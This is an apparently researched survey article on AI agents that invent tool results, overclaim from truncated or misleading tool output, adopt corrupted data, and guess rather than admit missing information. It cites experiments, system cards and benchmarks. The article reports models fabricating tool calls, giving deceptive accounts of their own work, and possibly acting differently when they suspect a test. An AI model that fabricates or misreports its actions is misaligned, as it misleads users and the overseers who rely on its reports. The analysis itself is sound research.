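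Bronder ran Qwen3-32B on 256 puzzles, twice each with different random seeds. The model looked up the field, as it should have, in 469 of the 512 runs. It gave a final answer without looking in 39, and the other four hit the length limit. In 33 of the 39, it named a candidate as established when the evidence couldn't establish one. These 33 failures came from 31 puzzles, 29 of which failed under only one of the two seeds.

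Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made the call in all 512 runs. Every puzzle in this set had a missing field, so a model that called the tool whether or not it needed to would get the same perfect score. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma is more careful.

Lucas might well have been the right answer, but Bronder's design gives no credit for a lucky guess. Every puzzle has two hidden versions, or worlds, which look identical to the model. Lucas is correct in the world where Emma's field is NO, but not in the one where it is YES. A program works out the answer for each permitted value of the missing field, without consulting the hidden value. If the answers differ, the model needed the lookup, and naming a candidate without it counts as unsupported in both worlds. For the same reason, the log summary's claim that an engineer restarted the pool is unsupported even if an engineer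 did restart it.

For each of the 33 unsupported answers, Bronder then continued the conversation three times from the point where the model had given the answer. The continuations used the same seed, and their tool responses had the same length and differed in a single character. The model withdrew all 33 answers when that character contradicted them and kept all 33 when it supported them. It also kept all 33 when the response came from the right location but contained no value.

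The effect therefore came entirely from the missing value, not from the extra turn. Bronder also changed which letter stood for which value from puzzle to puzzle, so the model couldn't have succeeded by retracting whenever it saw a particular letter.

In a separate experiment with 64 puzzles, the program made the lookup itself whenever it found an unsupported answer. It did this for 21 answers, of which ten were wrong and 11 happened to be right. Given the missing value, the model corrected all ten and kept the 11, which raised correct answers from 54 to 64. A rule that acted only on wrong answers would have needed to know the right ones in advance.

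The rule works because a program can list every value the missing field might take and solve the puzzle for each. To do the same for "who restarted the pool?", a program would need to be told what counts as an answer and where it would be recorded. Bronder also didn't measure how often the rule would cause needless lookups in ordinary use, although the answers to all 32 control puzzles with complete information stayed correct, 30 of them after redundant evidence was added.

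These results come from two models, each tested in one fixed setup, on two families of synthetic puzzles. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported answers varied widely, from 21 of 64 runs in one experiment to 33 of 512 in another. Gemma ran with sampling settings chosen for Qwen. It gave no unsupported answers, so the experiments couldn't test whether evidence would correct such answers from Gemma. The replays show that this failure can be easy to correct once detected, but they don't show how common it is in deployed agents.

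### Tool calls that never happened

An agent can also report the result of a call it never made. In some agent programs, this results from how the runtime handles text, even without an unusual error by the model.

Many early agents worked in a single stream of text. The prompt told the model to write a thought and then an action, which named a tool and its inputs. The runtime was supposed to run the tool and add the result under the heading "Observation", and the model would continue until it reached a final answer. But because a language model continues text, and an observation follows each action in these transcripts, the model is likely to write the observation itself unless something stops it after the action.

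In Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in the company's course on agents, Llama 4 Scout makes up a tool result. The user asks about the weather in London. The model writes a correct request to the weather tool but doesn't stop for the tool to run. Instead, it writes its own observation that London is partly cloudy at 12°C and repeats this as its final answer.

The remedy is a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the service halt generation. With "Observation:" as the stop sequence, the model's text ends after the tool request. The runtime can then run the tool, insert the real result and let the model continue. In the lesson, the stand-in weather tool returns sunny weather with low temperatures, and the model reports the same. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* likewise advises developers using an older text format to set the tag that closes a tool call as a stop sequence,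 so that Claude waits for the result.

Gurram's experiments lacked this precaution. The 13 agents ran in a text loop with no stop sequence, and the runtime checked for a final answer before it checked for an action. If a model wrote both at once, the run ended before the tool could start. No tool ran in 469 runs of the commercial models, and in 462 of these the model had written an action and a final answer together.

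The share of runs in which a model reported a tool result without calling a tool ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 per cent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are low estimates, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. They also describe models in this particular loop, where Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

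Such answers are hard to spot. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94 per cent of the baseline runs that Gurram could check, yet a scoring method that matched words from a reference text marked 63.4 per cent of its answers correct. A program that compared the calls and values with the real tool results accepted 5.6 per cent. Three human annotators labelled 100 runs and, by majority vote, accepted eight answers that described a plausible result from a tool that had never run. They could check the answers only against a description of each task, and most users have even less to check against.

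In current interfaces, the service itself stops the model after a tool request. When Claude requests a tool that the developer runs, Anthropic's service ends the response and gives tool use as the reason. The application then supplies the result, as it does in OpenAI's interface. A model can still write text that resembles a tool result, but the application controls the part of the conversation reserved for real results.

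That separation doesn't prevent a false claim in the answer itself. A forum post, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, describes 148 runs with five models. In one of its two experiments, the author asked questions such as the current weather in Tokyo, with and without tools, and searched the answers for phrases like "I searched" that matched no tool call. Asked for Apple's share price with no tools available, Qwen3 32B reasoned that it had a stock-price tool and answered $193.67. Llama 4, given the same question, replied that it couldn't access current prices.

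The post shows that this happens, but its rates are unreliable because each condition had only six to 14 trials. The 7.1 per cent reported for Llama 4 Maverick could be a single answer. The author concludes that Qwen3 failed and the Llama models passed, although Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout had the same rate of false claims, 16.7 per cent. Phrase matching can also miss false claims that are worded differently. Bronder also tested Qwen3-32B, and the same model invented Chethan's factory station, so these three sets of results may partly reflect the behaviour of one model.

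In Basu's system, the runtime protects the record of tool calls by signing a receipt for each call with a key the model never sees. If the model gives Apple's share price as $193.67 but the record contains no request for it, the figure didn't come from a tool, even if it was the right price that day.

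## Tool output that misleads the model reading it

A signed receipt can prove that a tool returned a particular text, but not that the text is right. The formatter may have misdescribed what the tool did, or the data may have been wrong from the start.

### Four defects in an archive's search tools

Jeffries found misleading formatters in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search 17,807 digitised historical documents. The assistant's date search fetched at most 20 documents. For 1920, its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. The formatter had counted only the documents it received and had no access to the total. The archive held more than 20 documents for each of 90 different years.

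Jeffries calls a formatter like this "warped" because the tool works but the formatter's text misleads the model about what the tool did. The system had four such defects.

| Defect | What the output misstates or omits | Case in the archive system |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much the tool searched | A search within a document read only the first million characters of each field, but reported a miss with "Searched the FULL text" |
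| Completeness | Whether the tool cut the list of results | "Found 20 document(s)", out of 4,772 |
| Uncertainty | Whether a value is an estimate | The tool guessed a page number from how far through the text a match came, and printed it as a fact |
| Provenance | What an identifier refers to | The output gave document numbers without saying that page scans had a separate numbering |

The scope defect led to false claims that text was absent. The tool reported its limit only when it found a match, but the limit matters most when it finds nothing. In one query, the search term first appeared 72 characters past the cut-off.

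A code review caught the uncertainty defect before it reached users, and Jeffries recreated it for the experiment. The provenance defect did reach users. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items, so an agent that requested a scan by document number got a success status and the wrong page. As a result, in one incident an agent gave a user a valid-looking reference to the wrong item.

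Singh and colleagues found comparable losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for scientific databases. One wrapper drops a field from the records of ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, and one search returns similar matches instead of exact ones. Their agent generally reported visible failures to the user, such as a refused login, but often did not report that a wrapper might have cut results short.

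### One result in two wordings

To measure the effect of the wording alone, Jeffries took 40 real tool results, ten for each defect, and wrote two versions of each, one with the defect and one that stated what was missing, as in "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, giving 1,200 answers. Jeffries used eight of the 40 cases to tune the grading rules, so the main results cover the other 32, with 120 answers for each defect in each wording.

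For each case, Jeffries listed in advance the claims that must not appear in an answer, because the database contradicted them or the evidence couldn't support them. Two models graded every answer and agreed on 96 per cent. A person settled the rest.

| Defect | Answers that overclaimed, defective wording | Answers that overclaimed, complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% |
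| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | 100% | 94% |

The 62 per cent rate is lower than the others because the rules allowed "the search found 20 documents" and forbade only claims about the whole archive. A user would probably take both kinds of statement to mean the same thing.

Most of the remaining uncertainty errors occurred when models reported an estimated archive page number as definite. The complete wording labelled "page 8 of 14" as an estimate, but the same line also gave the archive page number, 149, which the tool had derived from the same guess.

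In the provenance cases, the user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Just seven of 120 answers under the complete wording said that there was no scan number. But this repair was much smaller than the others. In the example Jeffries prints, it changed "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]", whereas the scope repair added sentences about what the tool hadn't searched. Saying plainly that the number doesn't identify a scan might have worked better. Jeffries recommends enforcing the distinction in code instead. For example, the scan viewer could reject any identifier that begins with "doc", although a model could still write the wrong number in its answer.

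The complete wordings also contained instructions. The scope version disclosed the million-character limit and included an instruction not to tell the user that the term was absent. The fall from 100 to 8 per cent is therefore the effect of disclosure and instruction together, and Jeffries didn't test either alone. The rates also don't show how common such errors are in practice, because Jeffries chose cases where the formatter was known to fail, and the models had to answer from one output without making another call.

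### Verifiers that read the same output

A verifier that compares an answer with the tool output can be misled by defects in the formatter's wording. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case, such as "The archive contains exactly 20 documents with dates indexed in the year 1920", and asked three models whether the output supported it. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts when the wording was defective and rejected them in all 90 when it was complete. For provenance, the complete wording reduced acceptances only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

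The verifiers had to judge only whether the output supported these answers, so accepting them was excusable. Jeffries therefore took 46 false answers that agents had actually written about scope and completeness, and varied both the question and the evidence.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted, tool output only | Accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
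| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers whether the answers were correct, instead of whether they were supported, did not help on its own because the verifiers had no evidence against the answers. Giving them the facts but still asking about support helped only partly. Verifiers that were given the facts and asked about correctness rejected every false answer.

### Repairing the header of the log search

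A coding agent can find these defects by comparing a formatter's text with the code behind it. Under Jeffries's audit prompt, the agent has to list every formatter in a codebase and report where the output omits or misstates information available in the code. On an old version of the archive system, Codex and Claude Code each found the two defects that were still present, and together they found twelve more. One was a search that silently returned only three of the five results it had retrieved.

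Jeffries knew the archive's defects when writing the prompt, so the better evidence comes from other people's software. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, the prompt revealed a tool that reported any message older than its history window as not found, and a maintainer accepted the fix. In Hermes, another such system, it revealed a file search that cut lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

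The header of the log search, "showing 5 of 48 matches", discloses the cap but not the period searched, the filter or how the tool chose the five lines. A fuller header might read:

```
Searched: checkout service log, every line from 02:00:00 to 03:00:00
Filter: lines containing "pool" or "timeout"
48 lines match. Showing the first 5 in time order.
43 later matches are NOT shown.
```

With the new header, the output now supports the claim that the first timeout came at 02:14:31, because the lines are in time order from the start of the hour. The claim that there were no payment errors is even weaker than before, because a payment error that contained neither word would be missing from all 48 matches. The header also shows that the 43 hidden lines come after the restart, so the evidence doesn't support presenting the restart as the end of the incident.

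The formatter has to fill in this header from what the tool did. If "every line" is a fixed phrase, the header will be wrong whenever a search stops early, which is the same mistake as "FULL text". Where counting all matches would be too slow, the tool can fetch six lines and show five, which is enough to tell whether there are more, though not how many.

Where the limit is disclosed may also matter. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a study of workplace agents, describes search tools that return at most five results and state this limit in their descriptions. When a search returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the full set. This is a single failure pattern, not a comparison of placements, but the limit is easy to state in the result itself. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) replaces an overlong result with its beginning and end, its original length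 and a truncation marker, and lets the model fetch the omitted part by character position.

A model may still ignore a range that the output states plainly. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions along with a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity. The models switched to the wrong answer on 29.3 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without any context. When asked separately whether such statements applied to the question, they recognised only 62.4 per cent as out of scope. The models had 8 to 32 billion parameters and had to reply with one letter and no reasoning, so stronger agents should do better. For a log search, a program can compare the hour requested with the hour searched, so the check doesn't rely on the model.

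### Plausible but wrong results

Tool output with a perfect header can still mislead the model if the values below it are wrong. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists several causes of wrong values, including outdated data, errors in the source and a model passing the wrong inputs.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on altered results from three tools. The tools were a web search, used for 418 factual questions; a sub-agent, which is another model that reads a document and returns a five-sentence summary; and a code runner, used for 300 arithmetic problems. The last column below covers only items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

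| Tool | Alteration | Wrong content reached the answer | Same, on items the model knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer, such as a former chancellor for the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | One main claim in the summary replaced with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | Every number scaled up or down by a factor of up to two, half with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

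The 68 per cent isn't alarming in itself, because it makes sense for an agent to use a search result rather than its memory when asked who holds an office today. The behaviour in the last column is harder to justify. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered results. Even when the results contained an absurd substitution, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models repeated it in 12.6 per cent of runs.

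Stronger models did somewhat better on a subset of 90 search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time overall, and 33 to 40 per cent of the time when they had known the right one. The subset is too small to compare these four models reliably.

The models often detected a problem but rarely warned the user. Two Qwen models with visible reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of the arithmetic runs where they adopted a false number, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent of those runs. Across search and code, 4.2 per cent of the answers that adopted wrong content carried a warning, and Muse Glimmer wrote two-thirds of those.

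The prompt probably contributed to this. In the arithmetic test, the prompt included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, so overruling the tool would have meant disobeying the prompt. Six of the models adopted the same outputs in 1.8 per cent of runs when they were presented as information from the user, and in 40.2 per cent when they came from the tool. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the label on the data can't explain the whole gap.

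### When a bad result is worse than none

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared misleading results with no results at all. They kept the agent's prompt, tools and step limit the same and changed only what each call returned. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the score below is F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The calculator row gives the percentage of problems solved.

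| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In the HotpotQA tests, the misleading results were passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o could answer about half the questions from memory but almost none after reading those passages. It used 7.8 of its eight permitted steps on average, so many runs may have ended while it was still searching. F1 gives zero both to no answer and to a false one, which does a reader far more harm, so a low score doesn't mean that the model reported falsehoods.

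The calculator test, a pilot with 100 problems, better reflects believable wrong figures because the tool's whole-number results were off by only about 10 per cent.

Persistent errors caused most of the drop in performance. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, Qwen's score on HotpotQA recovered to 39.1.

### Checking against the same source

An agent that suspects a tool result is wrong can check the data again. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with ToxicBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about small data tables. A program alters the tool's output before it reaches the agent but leaves the table itself correct. In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered output credits that amount to Store A. Because the amount is correct, it looks reasonable, and the agent can find the error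 only by checking the original rows.

Tao and Yin ran GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks. Altering tool outputs reduced its success rate from 92–99 per cent to 59–67 per cent, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points. In some runs the model never received an altered output, so the effect was larger in the runs where it did.

In these runs, the program altered only the first relevant output, so a second attempt was very effective. With Claude Haiku 4.5, running the task again from scratch and keeping the second answer raised the success rate from 89 to 100 per cent. Asking the second run to verify the first answer raised it to only 90 per cent. The automatic scorer may have exaggerated this gap, because when people graded a set of 20 tasks, both methods scored 100 per cent.

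Tao and Yin then let the program alter later outputs as well. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked the data again and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data, so the agent found the same error again. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but an automatic comparison found the correct answer in only one of the 23.

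A smaller experiment with 24 tasks on public data separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of the decision to check. When the second attempt received clean data, agents that started again were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the data was still fully corrupted, neither group was ever right.

Repeating the log search would therefore expose a temporary fault in the search tool. But to detect lines that the log collector dropped before storing them, the agent would need a different source, such as the database's own record of timeouts.

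### Trusting the tool or doubting it

A model can follow a rule to report only what the tool returned and still make errors like these. If the output names Store A, then Store A is the grounded answer to the revenue question, even though it is wrong. In *MisleadQA*, a false statement about the right year or place led models to abandon a correct answer in 75.4 per cent of cases. An instruction to answer only from the context would require them to abandon it every time.

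The opposite rule, to distrust the tool, lets back in the remembered values that grounding is meant to keep out. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) used 542 factual questions for which it was known whether the tool and the model's memory were each right. Four small instruction-tuned models accepted a correct tool over a wrong memory in 86.0 to 93.1 per cent of cases, but kept a correct remembered answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5 to 17.1 per cent.

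Further training on examples of both kinds raised the first figure for one of the models, Mistral 7B, from 10.9 to 53.4 per cent, but lowered the second from 86.0 to 57.9. After a tool error, the model declined to answer in 16.2 per cent of cases, down from 73.9, so training it to resist bad results had also made it more willing to answer when it had no results.

Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model has a better source for the answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. The models repeated the planted error in 59.6 per cent of the answers, gave a different wrong answer in 36.2 per cent, and recalled the correct answer from memory in 4.3 per cent.

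Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when they filtered out search results that disagreed between two identical queries. At the highest level of corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success by 27 points on the 73 questions Qwen could answer from memory and made no clear difference on the other 227. The filter lowered the overall score for Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer fewer questions from memory.

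Yang and colleagues tried three prompts meant to make the model neither fully trust nor fully doubt the tool's result. In Compare, they told the model to weigh the result against its own knowledge. In Verify, they told it to run one substantially different check if the two conflicted. In Disclose, they told it to state any unresolved conflict in its answer. The figures are averages for six models.

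| Prompt | Search: correct with good results | Search: adopted bad results | Code: correct with good results | Code: adopted bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 94.2% | 75.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 99.9% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

The Compare prompt had the largest effect when search results were bad but reduced accuracy when they were good. Part of its advantage is also an artefact, because the prompts changed which questions exposed a model to the altered answer. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption of the altered answer appears to fall by 16 points, but it fell by only three on the questions where the model saw that answer under both prompts. The Verify prompt did not reduce accuracy. It had little chance to do better in search, since the researchers altered the follow-up results too.

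Disclose looks weakest on a measure that counts an answer as adopting the bad result if its final line gives the wrong value, even when the text above explains the conflict. This is unfair to Disclose, because that explanation may be the most useful part for a person reading a summary. Two annotators who judged 100 conflicts for Varlamov and colleagues generally preferred answers that pointed out the disagreement over answers that chose one side without mentioning it.

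The model has no stored information about the checkout log, so if it rejects a line, it can only leave a gap or invent a replacement. Doubt about a line is still a good reason to run another search or add a warning.

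## How training and reasoning affect the tendency to fill gaps

Suppose the person asking about the checkout service also wants to know how long each request waited before it timed out, but the log doesn't record this. A model can say so, or it can guess the usual "30 seconds". Its training affects which it does, and any reasoning it writes before answering may too.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

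A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing score worse on average than "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of a guess is p − k(1 − p). "I don't know" still scores zero, so guessing is better only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To discourage answers below a chosen confidence t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t).

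Suppose the model gives "30 seconds" a 40 per cent chance of being right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of guessing | Score for "I don't know" | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.0 | 0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. (They list a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They think separate hallucination tests would have little effect while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

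Access to tools doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still pays whenever a search fails to settle the question.

The same paper explains why models produce plausible errors. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on that task, minus some terms that are usually small. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays or the timeout setting of a private service, are hard to judge and therefore hard to generate correctly. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

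The scoring argument shows that guessing is the best strategy for a model trained to maximise such scores, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from this training. Human preferences may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and that a reward model, which learns from those ratings to score answers during training, picks up the same preference.

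Even a test that penalises wrong answers can reward a model for guessing values that the tool output doesn't contain. If a log omits a figure but the model is 80 per cent sure it is "30 seconds", guessing raises the model's expected score under a three-point penalty. A test of grounding has to reject unsupported values even when they are true, as Bronder's puzzles did with lucky guesses.

Models still guess, and they seldom say so. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes questions that leave out what they refer to. When models answered these instead of asking for clarification, they were wrong 52.0 per cent of the time. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, although the automatic text search used to count them may have missed some wordings. Across all the questions in the study, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. The study put its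 questions directly to models, so these rates don't apply to summaries of tool output.

### Missing images and broken tools

If scoring encourages guessing, rewarding models for admitting failure should reduce it. OpenAI tried this when training GPT-5. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with broken tools or missing inputs, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

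OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. It then measured the share of responses that it classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
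| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The two models differ in much more than this training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the training. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, the share the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44 to 53 per cent.

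The problem with missing images came back within months. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 answered 88.8 per cent of questions about missing charts when the prompt imposed a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer". With lenient formats, it answered 54 per cent. GPT-5.1 answered about 34 per cent in both cases.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 put the format instruction ahead of abstaining. That explains the gap between 54 and 88.8 per cent, but not the rise from 34 to 54 per cent. The same conflict can arise in a tool summary if a report template requires a whole number of failed orders and has no way to record "unknown". If the tool output doesn't include that number, the model has to break the template to report this accurately.

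Other results in the same update were better. GPT-5.2's deception rate with broken browsing tools was 9.1 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.1's. In real use, the deception rate fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent. Deception here includes lying about what tools returned or which tools ran, as well as inventing facts and citations. OpenAI measured the real-use rates with programs that monitored the models' written reasoning, so the figures may miss false statements that the reasoning didn't reveal.

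Anthropic tests models with requests for tools they don't have and with requests that lack context because they refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the percentage of responses in which the model made nothing up. Mythos Preview scored 84.8 per cent on missing tools and 93.8 per cent on missing context. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.0 per cent on missing tools. Earlier models often wrote both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had run, whereas Mythos Preview responded that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

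Anthropic has also measured how honestly models describe their own coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, puts the rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is in a less capable class of models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

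Models may also behave better in these tests than in ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum writer cheema discusses Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts, internal signals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. A model might admit that an attachment is missing when it treats the situation as a test, but invent the contents for a customer. This problem is less likely to affect OpenAI's figures for real use.

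A model doesn't need to refuse whenever information is missing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses context to fill routine gaps in instructions and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. This makes sense for a vague request such as "last night's errors", where the model can reasonably choose the hours and state its choice. Context can suggest what the user meant, but the model can't use it to work out a value missing from the log, such as how long a request waited.

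### Training for reasoning

Developers improve models' reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this also makes models more likely to make up tools.

The benchmark uses 296 tools and tests each in two conditions. In the first, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the prompt provides none. In the second, the prompt provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that the necessary tool isn't available. A judge model counts a response as a hallucination if it invents a tool or tries to use the irrelevant one.

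Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on tool-use tasks with the same data and reward rule. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other acted directly. The researchers then tried two remedies on the reasoning version. The last column shows the model's average reward on the tool-use tasks, a measure of how useful it was.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
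|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to act directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, with an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

To test whether the rise in hallucination came only from teaching the model to call tools too readily, the researchers trained the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Its hallucination rate still rose in both conditions as it got better at mathematics.

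Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is most closely associated with the increase. Comparing the two trained versions supports this, but the reasoning version also learned the task far better: its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other version. Some of its extra hallucinations may come from learning more thoroughly that a tool call earns a reward. The incentive to guess could also contribute to the result in mathematics, since every training problem has an answer and the model isn't trained to say that it can't find one.

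The prompt may also have inflated the 100 per cent figure, because in the irrelevant-tool condition it told reasoning models to think first and then call functions. Calling a calculator for a weather question counts as a hallucination even if the model never reports a temperature, so the figure does not mean that every user would have received a false answer.

Adding an instruction not to use any tools that weren't explicitly provided reduced the rates by only 2.7 and 1.1 percentage points. Preference training, in which the model learns to prefer one of two responses, worked much better. In the preferred responses, the model said so when the tool was missing. When the tool was available, the model used it, so that training wouldn't teach it to refuse everything.

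Preference training removed almost half of the reward the model had gained from learning to reason. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they tested only one preference-training method on one small model. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 give some reason to doubt that claim. The company rewarded the model for honestly reporting failure while also training it to reason. The resulting model was more capable overall and fabricated far less often when its tools were broken.

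### Reasoning during a task

A model's training and the reasoning it writes during a task can have different effects on its tendency to fill gaps. Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning by repeating their broken-tool experiment with agents that produced only actions. The fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, with increases for all four models and every type of fault. When the tool returned partial data, the rate rose from 38 to 52 per cent.

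Writing out their reasoning hardly changed how often the agents answered correctly (45.6 per cent with reasoning and 45.5 without), but it made them less likely to give a wrong answer when they couldn't solve a task. Without reasoning, fabrications replaced some honest failures, which fell from 37.1 to 28.9 per cent. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete before using it.

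The results in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) seem to point the other way. The study tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family, on multi-step tasks in simulated systems for travel booking, share trading and other services. Once per run, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter or returned a plausible wrong value. A judge model read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

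Agents reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs where the call returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 per cent where it returned a wrong value and no error. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of comparable runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8 per cent includes some false alarms.

| After a fault | Reasoning model minus ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Treated the result as a problem | −9.3 points |
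| Changed its next action | +10.4 points |
| Reached the expected final state | −2.4 points, within chance |

The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, compared with 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The Claude result didn't hold up under a different statistical analysis. Adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check every tool result made no clear difference to either member of the Claude pair.

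Kraishan measures noticing by what the agent wrote, so an agent that recognised a bad result and changed course without comment counts as not having noticed it. Some reasoning models may have done this, which would explain why they changed their actions more often while flagging fewer problems. Even then, a reader of the final summary wouldn't learn about the fault.

The measure of recovery has a different weakness. It compares the final state of the simulated system with the state after a fault-free run. When a tool returned a wrong value, agents reached the expected state in 60.4 per cent of runs, close to the 63.3 per cent agreement between two fault-free runs. But the final state can be right when the agent's report is wrong, as with the airline agent that misquoted a fare. The finding that reasoning models recovered no better is therefore weak evidence about whether their reports were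 more accurate.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared agents that wrote some reasoning with agents that wrote none. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary ones but told them all to work step by step, so the ordinary models could also reason in their messages. The reasoning models had an additional thinking phase of up to 2,048 tokens. Both results could be right if a little written reasoning helps an agent catch bad data and the additional phase adds no further benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both studies, so the choice of models can't be the only reason the results differ.

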